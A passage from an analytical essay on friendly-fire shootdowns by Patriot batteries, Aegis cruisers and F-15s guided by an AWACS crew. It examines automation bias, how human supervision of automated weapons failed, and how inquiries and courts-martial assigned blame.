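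The standby setting had the same mechanical effect as the key on an Aegis ship. When the officer in Galluch's simulator turned the key to green, everyone knew that missiles would leave within seconds, but the Patriot director took the equivalent step from a different command post without realizing that it amounted to permission to fire. Standby also didn't produce the second look that commanders wanted. According to Riggs, the crew could have called up "track amplification data" to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors were leaving before anyone could check.

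Switching to semi-automatic mode would have given the director what he seems to have wanted, launchers ready to fire but waiting for approval. It would also have slowed the response to a real ballistic missile. Requiring operators to read the track data before readying the launchers would have had a smaller drawback, a delay of a few seconds, and would have used the standby period for an actual check.

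### Why two radars agreed on a missile that wasn't there

Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley gives a slightly different explanation, in which electromagnetic interference between radars created a track that matched no real object. The interceptor Hawley describes, a PAC-3, uses its own radar seeker to steer into its target. The seeker found no missile and locked onto the F/A-18 instead.

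*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, partly reconciles the two. When Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory. If that happened here, the batteries detected a real aircraft but displayed a missile track that their own radars had helped to create.

It would also mean that the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than the operators thought. Suppose each radar shows a false missile in 1 case out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will make the same mistake in only 1 case out of 10,000. But if the interference that causes a false missile on one radar always causes one on the other, both will show it in 1 case out of 100, and the second report adds nothing. Operators can't judge how much a confirmation is worth unless they know what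 makes the sensors fail.

### What the crews could have noticed

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had few signs of a fault. They could have known that they had no Mode 1 codes and a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. These were reasons to be cautious about any identification, but they didn't show that this one was wrong. The evidence most likely to have changed the crew's minds was a change in the Tornado's flight path, which they would have seen only if they had waited.

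The battalion involved in the loss of the F/A-18 had far more warning. Before the invasion, Riggs watched its soldiers in Kuwait track what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The system also showed tracks where there was no aircraft. One officer reported the problem to higher command daily, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice. By April the crews also knew about the Tornado, and their screens showed friendly aircraft in the area.

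The track on 2 April was more convincing than most, however. Riggs's sources said that it didn't resemble any false track the crew had seen, and that it came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Intelligence officers had warned of heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala. The crew had reason to suspect both a real attack and a system fault, and only seconds to decide which to believe.

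The number of friendly aircraft gave them another reason for doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the computer mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile and identified every real missile correctly. It would show 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, so 82% of its missile symbols would be wrong. If it mistook only one sortie in 10,000, about 31% would still be wrong.

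Those error rates are illustrative, and a crew should sometimes fire despite a high chance of error. If a missile strike would do nine times the harm of a mistaken shot, which is plausible for a chemical warhead aimed at troops, the threshold for stopping under the earlier formula is 90%, so a crew that saw an 82% chance of error should still fire. But that assumes the crew can't learn more before deciding. In this case, checking the target's speed might have shown whether it was a missile.

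Riggs's sources said that a battery about 100 miles further south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile. That battery had more time, and its officers held back to examine the flight data despite orders to launch, so the aircraft survived. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen supposed missiles at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Sources believed that those tracks were also friendly aircraft.

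These cases suggest that ordinary Patriot crews could catch the error if they had time to check or good reason to distrust the screen. The evidence isn't strong, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and Riggs gives inconsistent descriptions of how the Tornado appeared on radar. The officers who delayed also took a serious risk. If the missile had been real, an inquiry might have asked why they disobeyed an order to defend their own troops.

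### What the Army already knew

The faults predated 2003. *The Human Side of Automation*, which Hawley first drafted in 1992, warned about using automatic mode in this way. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley had reason to remember such praise, but test results support him.

CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing of one's own side) in tests from the early 1990s. Patriot had further friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these exercises, crews firing simulated missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS he believed that the programme's managers knew about the problem but gave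 priority to hitting targets.

Testers had identified the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew. *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre's finding that operational tests had revealed the risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected it or included it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4's poor performance in combat was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises, and was puzzled that the military had never found the resolve to fix it.

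Information gathered closer to the war didn't reach the crews either. According to Riggs, John Pike of the think tank Global Security found an internal report that the Army had posted online by mistake. It described false missile tracks that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen before the invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Sharing the experience could have minimized the problem, according to the report. These warnings were available for months or years before the crews needed them.

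The false tracks in Kuwait could have served the same purpose as the log proposed earlier for Phalanx and Aegis. The battalion was already reporting them to higher command, but no one responded by changing the software, the engagement mode or the crews' instructions. By the third day of the invasion, Riggs had still seen no change in the rules of engagement.

### Who took the blame

Nobody faced charges or discipline over the Tornado shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

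The F/A-18 shootdown came closer to having consequences for an individual. Hawley writes that an Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't terminated the engagement after launch, though the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". A reprimand is an administrative measure in the US Army, so her statement doesn't quite rule one out, but Hawley doesn't say that anyone issued it.

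The board's criticism looks harsh given the missiles' short flight time. White radioed that he had seen the missiles launch, and Navy officials told his father that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds, according to NBC News. His father told CBS that it was probably over within four seconds. If the director had not expected a launch, he would have had only that long to realize that missiles were in the air, recognize the track as false and get an abort order to the battery. A better criticism would be that, before the launch, he gave an order without establishing what it would do and soldiers broke the procedures for readying the launchers.

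That criticism points to negligence at most. By Hawley's account, the director thought he was making the weapon ready, so he can't have knowingly accepted the risk that his order would fire it at a friendly aircraft. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show that he knew about the automatic mode and gave the order anyway. The operators' knowledge of earlier false tracks would make a stronger case only if they realized that this track might also be false. Central Command's finding that they were "increasingly confident" in it suggests they did not.

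Several critics put the responsibility on the Army rather than on the crews that fired. Ted Postol, an MIT professor who had testified to Congress about Patriot's failures in 1991, told Riggs that the Army's knowledge of the problem "raises questions of negligence". Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation into those failures, told CBS that the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first incidents. White's father criticized the Army for not warning pilots, but told The Washington Post that he did not hold the "young men" who fired responsible.

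Hawley mainly blames the way the Army trained and used its crews. It trusted the system naively, taught rote drills, and failed to recognize that supervising an automatic weapon differs from operating a manual one. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if its manual calls for human control. The general who commissioned his study described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at watching for rare failures, so even good training may not be enough.

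*Machine Failing* traces the accidents back to how the Pentagon bought the software. Under a "waterfall" process, the Army and Raytheon fixed the requirements at the start and left most testing with users until the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Operators then had to compensate for problems the designers had not solved. It argues that more experienced crews would probably not have made much difference, because the identification faults left them too little time and information to override the computer. This is persuasive for the Tornado, whose transponder was silent, but less so for the F/A-18, because the crew could have pressed a tab to see data that could have exposed the error, and another battery apparently used that data.

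Design and training are also harder to separate than this debate suggests. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, and treat organisations as a source of automation bias alongside individual users and technical design. An Aegis captain approves the rules for automatic fire and can test them on local traffic with the weapons disabled. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had inherited criteria for identifying missiles from all over the world, and had been trained to trust the result. A crew in that position is much less responsible for the rules than a captain who tested them.

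### What changed afterwards

In April 2003, Coyle told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, tightened the rules after the F/A-18 shootdown. It took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific approval for every shot. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

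The RAF inquiry also led to changes for aircrew. The commander who reviewed it recommended that every crew check their aircraft's identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure in that equipment. These measures let someone discover that a transponder isn't responding while the crew can still choose another route home.

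The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. But the Board found that the system's largely automatic operation, which might suit a heavy missile attack, did not suit skies full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for better identification and links between air defence systems. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

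The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. He also says training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made the same kind of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

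Requiring the Air Force's approval gave the decision to people with a better view of friendly aircraft, but it took time that crews often don't have when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Patriot had no more ballistic missiles to engage during the invasion, so the Army never learned what harm the extra caution would have done.

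## Two shootdowns by Aegis ships: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force made crews get approval for every shot. Approval only helps if the person giving it knows what the target is. At least twice, the captain of a US Navy Aegis cruiser has decided to fire at a harmless aircraft. In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's equipment showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was diving. In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The ship's equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the crew on watch believed it was working.

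### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US inquiry into the airliner's loss and compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The tapes recorded what the radar detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two closest advisers called up on their consoles.

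The *Vincennes* had started firing at Iranian gunboats four minutes before the airliner took off. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian military, 27 minutes late, and its normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

About three minutes after take-off, a sailor reported an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship radioed warnings and got no reply. Captain Will Rogers told the regional naval commander that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no live data link to the ship, so his agreement rested on the same mistaken identification. At 20 miles Rogers held off because the ship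 had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm an attack. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, and the missiles hit it at 8.

No automatic mode fired the missiles. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but with its hold-fire control on.

Seven minutes and 8 seconds passed between detection and impact. Rogers knew about the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide. Rogers spent much of the time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment around the command centre.

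### A climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

| | Recorded by the ship's equipment | Reported by the crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing; 445 knots in the later report |
| Identification signal | Mode III only, which any aircraft can send | Mode II as well, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
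| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the usual line and veering towards another US ship |

The false identification began with an awkward design in the equipment for querying transponders. After a sailor selected an aircraft, his set kept receiving replies from the aircraft's original position unless he adjusted it by hand. He left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, and Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The main computer never linked that signal to the airliner, but the sailor announced an F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" next to the track on the large display in front of the captain.

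The altitude reports are harder to explain. The large displays couldn't show altitude, so officers had to read it from a small readout or listen for it. As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, a petty officer whose job was to relay information began calling out that it was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning he had become certain that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer had called out the range, which was falling, and his listeners had taken it for altitude.

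A mix-up over track numbers may have contributed. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, but its number then changed to 4131. The tapes show an operator calling up 4474 a few minutes later, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots in the ship's report, though this may be a coincidence. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but anyone who asked about the old number would still have got another aircraft's data.

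Several sailors remembered seeing the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to the tapes, it was at 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered that later reading. A court with only the crew's testimony might well have found that the aircraft was diving. The public heard the crew's version first, when Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The inquiry contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

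### Checks that took seconds

Rogers's chief adviser on air attacks had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. Crist found that for the final minute and 40 seconds the adviser passed on the petty officer's reports without looking at the console, even though the reports must have sounded increasingly hysterical. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, since the crew believed a colleague over the computer. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

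Rogers also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the captain objects. He supervised his crew much as an on-the-loop operator supervises a weapon, and he too relied on a summary he had little time to check.

One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says another officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and there was a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

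The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrimage flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing this. The captain of the *Sides* decided the aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because his ship wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't heading for it. But two of his reasons, the lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, applied equally to the *Vincennes*.

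The *Vincennes* crew also gave too much weight to the aircraft's silence. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known which aircraft the ship meant. US ships in the region seldom had to challenge airliners, because most flew high on routes that made them easy to identify. Of the 150 challenges the ships issued over the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. A crew used to those numbers would expect an aircraft that needed challenging to be military, but the numbers were a poor guide to an airliner that had just left a military airfield and was still climbing.

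### A letter of censure, issued and withdrawn

The reviewers disagreed about whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had almost no time left. Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had already held fire once for lack of confirmation, so he was still looking for evidence, and the inquiry called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

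Crowe also argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This would make the probability of error almost irrelevant. But under the formula used earlier, the difference between a probable F-14 and an unknown aircraft on an airline route matters a great deal, because nearly 300 people on the aircraft were potentially at risk.

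Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used and that nobody had been negligent, and he recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Crist agreed about Rogers but sent the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for not making sure that what he told Rogers was accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the adviser as Commander Lustig. Crowe did not consider Lustig culpable and added that a letter meant to be private served no purpose amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn on 19 August.

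Crowe defended the crew's reliance on one another, rightly saying that nobody can double-check every piece of data during combat, but the adviser had to check only one number. Crowe himself recommended that officers in that position confirm important reports, particularly those that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire. The inquiry also recommended letting the large displays show altitude, finding a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft, and training crews to identify airliners in a war zone.

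On the facts in the report, the adviser could be accused of negligence at most, because he believed what he passed on. Rogers had heard that the aircraft might be commercial, so an accusation of recklessness against him would depend mainly on whether the risk was justified. If he believed that an F-14 was diving at his ship, he would have had a strong argument that it was.

### Two jets coming in to land

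In December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was running air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The carrier had just launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles earlier than the crew expected. The group shot down two of the missiles and two drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

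Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, released with redactions a year later. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s were still returning to the carrier, and the ship's systems showed them as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one interceptor at each, about a minute apart.

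The pilot and weapons officer in the leading jet, a tanker, saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Rescuers picked up both. The crew of the jet behind, which had just taken fuel from the tanker, saw the explosion and then another interceptor turning towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The interceptor's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before falling into the sea. According to The Washington Times (2025), it deactivated before impact. That could mean someone aborted it, but the more detailed accounts don't mention an abort, and the pilot's acceleration may have been enough to avoid it. The ship also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it.

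At about the time of the shots, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to hold or cease fire. An immediate order might have prevented the shot at the second jet or allowed the crew to abort the interceptor.

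TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that some people tried to stop the firing, but their cease-fire calls went unheard or ignored. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning the crew didn't speak up firmly enough against a mistake. As in 1988, the captain also had to cope with the strain on his crew. Task & Purpose reports that physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening.

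### Faults people had seen for weeks

Most of the *Gettysburg*'s means of recognizing friendly aircraft were impaired that night. Its identification equipment wasn't working properly. Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems. A missing "friendly" label was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

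Several sailors told investigators that the identification equipment had often failed before the shootdown, sometimes by displaying old information or by not matching replies to the right tracks. Link 16 had become noticeably worse over the preceding weeks. Air Force Times reports that the strike group had done almost nothing about the identification failures.

According to TWZ, the sailors on duty during the shootdown didn't know that the identification equipment was down, and the crew hadn't properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that this equipment and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense (2025) likewise lists the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology among the causes. The sailors may have known that the equipment was generally unreliable without knowing that it had failed that night. Intermittent faults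 make this mistake easy because each recovery gives people reason to think the problem is over.

People had come to treat the degraded equipment as normal, at least in the sense that they kept using it the same way without fixing it. There is weaker evidence that a senior officer knew the full list of faults and accepted the risk. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw. He was admitting that he failed to assess the risk, which is different from knowingly accepting it.

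The Patriot battalion in 2003 reported false tracks to higher command every day and got no useful answer, whereas the reports on the *Gettysburg* didn't go high enough up the chain of command for commanders to have to answer them.

### How a known defect changes the decision

The defects on the *Gettysburg* amounted to a fault warning weeks before anyone had to decide whether to fire. But a warning as vague as "the identification equipment has problems" is of little use to a supervisor because it doesn't specify which evidence to discount.

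As an illustration, suppose 100 tracks approach a ship during a raid. Of these, 80 are friendly aircraft and 20 are missiles, and no missile ever shows up as friendly.

| | Identification working | Identification degraded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of friendly aircraft that don't show as friendly | 2% | 30% |
| Friendly aircraft shown as unknown | 1.6 | 24 |
| Missiles shown as unknown | 20 | 20 |
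| Chance that an unknown track is friendly | 7% | 55% |

The screen looks the same in both cases. A supervisor who knows about the fault should think an unknown track is probably friendly, while one who doesn't know will be about 93% sure it's a missile. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire would do equal harm, the informed supervisor should hold fire, but the uninformed one will shoot.

If the missile would do nine times as much harm as the mistaken shot, even the informed supervisor should fire at a 55% chance that the track is a missile, assuming there is no time to learn more. The warning is therefore mainly useful for showing a crew when to check again. A strike group that knew about the fault could have required a radio call to the carrier before anyone fired at an unknown track near its landing pattern. It could also have kept the early-warning aircraft and the cruiser from losing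 radar coverage at the same time, or told the cruiser's crew whenever a jet was still in the air.

A known defect also affects blame, but a supervisor may know that equipment often fails without knowing that it has failed now. If he has heard about earlier failures but assumes the equipment is working again, he is probably negligent rather than reckless, unless he suspects it is still faulty and deliberately avoids asking. The organisation can be at fault well before the supervisor is, if it had weeks to pass on the warning and didn't.

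### Two captains and two standards

The *Gettysburg* investigation was much harder on the ship's captain than Fogarty had been on the captain of the *Vincennes*, even though nobody died. It found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. It called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*) and said that action at several levels could have prevented it.

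The two inquiries judged the captains on different information. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The *Gettysburg* investigators asked whether the decision was right given the "totality of information" available, which The Washington Times says included "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, because consoles around him showed the correct altitude. The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, might have fared better by Fogarty's standard, since his crew had mistaken the jets for missiles and didn't know that the equipment was down.

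Fogarty's standard protects a captain from blame for other people's mistakes, but it can also reward one who doesn't ask questions. The later standard encourages a captain to find out what information the ship has, though it can require more than anyone could take in during a raid. The investigators partly answered that objection by looking at what Hodges could have done beforehand. According to TWZ, they found that he had the ability to understand and mitigate both the faulty equipment and his watch team's poor proficiency, a finding expressed in the language of negligence.

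Hodges had some grounds for suspicion. When commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence that evening, he was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns, so he knew that the plan for friendly aircraft had changed. But the *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not taken part in planning the strikes. Those arrangements were at least partly beyond his control, and the investigators acknowledged that other people's earlier decisions had constrained him.

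Hodges left his command in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't say whether the Navy fired him for cause. A senior officer told reporters there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved, but the Navy wouldn't say what they were. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. The identification problem affected ships across the fleet, so other crews had also been at risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for an unknown one.

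## Prosecutions after shootdowns: northern Iraq in 1994 and Tehran in 2020

The Patriot and Aegis shootdowns led to inquiries, letters and new rules, but apparently no trials. Two other shootdowns did lead to trials. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while the crew of an American radar plane monitored the area. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people.

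Humans launched the missiles in both shootdowns, F-15 pilots in Iraq and an operator in Iran, so neither case involved autonomous firing. But Captain Jim Wang, the American officer tried over the Iraq shootdown, had a job much like that of a human-on-the-loop supervisor. Prosecutors accused him of failing to warn the pilots.

### Five minutes of friendly signals

The United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. An AWACS radar plane flew over Turkey, and its crew had to warn coalition aircraft of threats and identify every unknown aircraft in the no-fly zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the crew divided the work. Wang was the senior director and supervised the controllers. One controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. A separate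 officer on board, the Airborne Command Element, could order fighters to stop an engagement.

The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, but the fighter pilots did not. The day's flight schedule listed no times for the helicopters. The pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had unknown contacts on radar, but none of the crew mentioned the helicopters.

The AWACS data tape shows that the crew could have noticed friendly identification signals from the helicopters starting about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals were intermittent at first, became more frequent over the next three minutes, and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters appeared too close together on the screens for the crew to pick out the helicopters. The helicopters were therefore easiest to identify before the situation looked dangerous, and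 a supervisor who started checking only when the fighters closed in would have been too late.

The F-15 pilots also had a clue that the helicopters were friendly. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, said he had at first received a valid reply to his encrypted query. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. When the pilots flew past to look at the helicopters, Wickson looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. They mistook the Black Hawks' external fuel tanks for the weapons on an Iraqi Hind.

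The pilots didn't need to hurry. An officer who was directing the day's flights from the ground told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. But the AWACS crew may not have realized how soon the pilots would fire. The Airborne Command Element testified that he was considering whether the helicopters were part of an Iraqi trap, and that he didn't think the pilots had committed to an attack. A week earlier, an officer in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to abandon an intercept. They ignored him several times before obeying, and could have fired in the meantime. Some later asked him whether he was a "combat player".

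### What dereliction of duty requires

Dereliction of duty is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a particular duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it. The failure must be wilful or result from neglect or "culpable inefficiency", which means inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. The Manual for Courts-Martial excludes failures caused by ineptitude alone, and gives the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify.

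The basic offence doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed, so it is much easier to charge than homicide. According to GAO, the officer who first investigated the AWACS crew thought some of them could be charged with negligent homicide but would not be convicted, because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The misidentification seems foreseeable, since radar crews have to identify unknown aircraft partly because fighter pilots can get it wrong. The argument would be weaker still for an automatic weapon, because the supervisor is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

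The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Wang faced three charges of dereliction and up to nine months in prison. The maximum was three months for each neglectful dereliction and six for each wilful one, so the Air Force was probably alleging neglect. If so, it was arguing that Wang should have realized the helicopters were friendly, and it didn't need to show that he had realized this and kept quiet.

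### The only officer on trial

Wang's lawyer argued that the Air Force was scapegoating him for the failure of its whole control system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges*. Considerable evidence supported this. An official who took part in the disciplinary investigations told GAO that more than 130 separate mistakes had contributed to the shootdown. Time reported that Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded the operation, testified at the trial that the F-15 pilots had violated the rules of engagement.

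On 20 June 1995, after a three-week trial, the jury acquitted Wang on all charges. The Roanoke Times' *`Friendly Fire' Officer Acquitted* (1995) reports that the nine men and one woman deliberated for five hours. Military juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't establish that a radar crew has no duty to warn. The jurors may have doubted that the duty was Wang's in particular, or that he had neglected it. Prosecutors could use the tape to prove that friendly signals reached the plane, but not that Wang was looking at them.

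Sharing a duty can also make it less likely that anyone performs it. The Air Force charged five officers aboard the AWACS. In a hypothetical case, an officer who was solely responsible might warn the pilots 80% of the time. If all five stayed that alert and acted independently, they would all keep silent only about once in 3,000 times. But if each assumed that someone else was handling it and spoke up only 20% of the time, they would all keep silent 33% of the time, compared with 20% for one officer who was solely responsible. Each of the five could also blame the other four, which makes it harder to convict any of them.

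The Air Force's decisions about everyone else strengthened the impression that it had singled out a scapegoat. GAO reported that the Air Force charged eight officers in all, although newspapers reported six. The table gives the outcomes for the two pilots and the five officers on the AWACS.

| Officer | Charge | Outcome | Further penalty, August 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, senior director | Dereliction | Acquitted | Barred from controlling aircraft for at least three years |
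| The two controllers | Dereliction | Reprimands | Same as Wang |
| Mission crew commander and Airborne Command Element | Dereliction | Reprimands | None |
| Wickson, lead pilot | None | Reprimand | Barred from flying for three years |
| Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, wingman | Dereliction and negligent homicide | Charges dropped; reprimand | Same as Wickson |

Wickson fired first and told May to fire, but he was never charged. The Air Force gave him immunity in exchange for his testimony against May, who faced 26 charges of negligent homicide. GAO points out that the immunity was limited, because prosecutors could still have charged Wickson using evidence from other sources.

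The case against May depended on the order of two radio calls. Wickson had asked him to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and May replied "Tally two". May later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The accident board thought Wickson had reasonably understood the reply as confirmation. But the officer who heard the case concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, and so had relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. That reasoning may suit a wingman following a flight leader, but it couldn't apply to the supervisor of an automatic weapon, who has a duty to check because the weapon is already set to fire.

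General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, imposed the further penalties after finding that several officers' performance evaluations omitted their failures. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that some of those reprimanded had since received promotions, awards or choice assignments. Fogleman penalized Wang despite the acquittal, which was legally possible because an administrative penalty doesn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

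### Snook's practical drift

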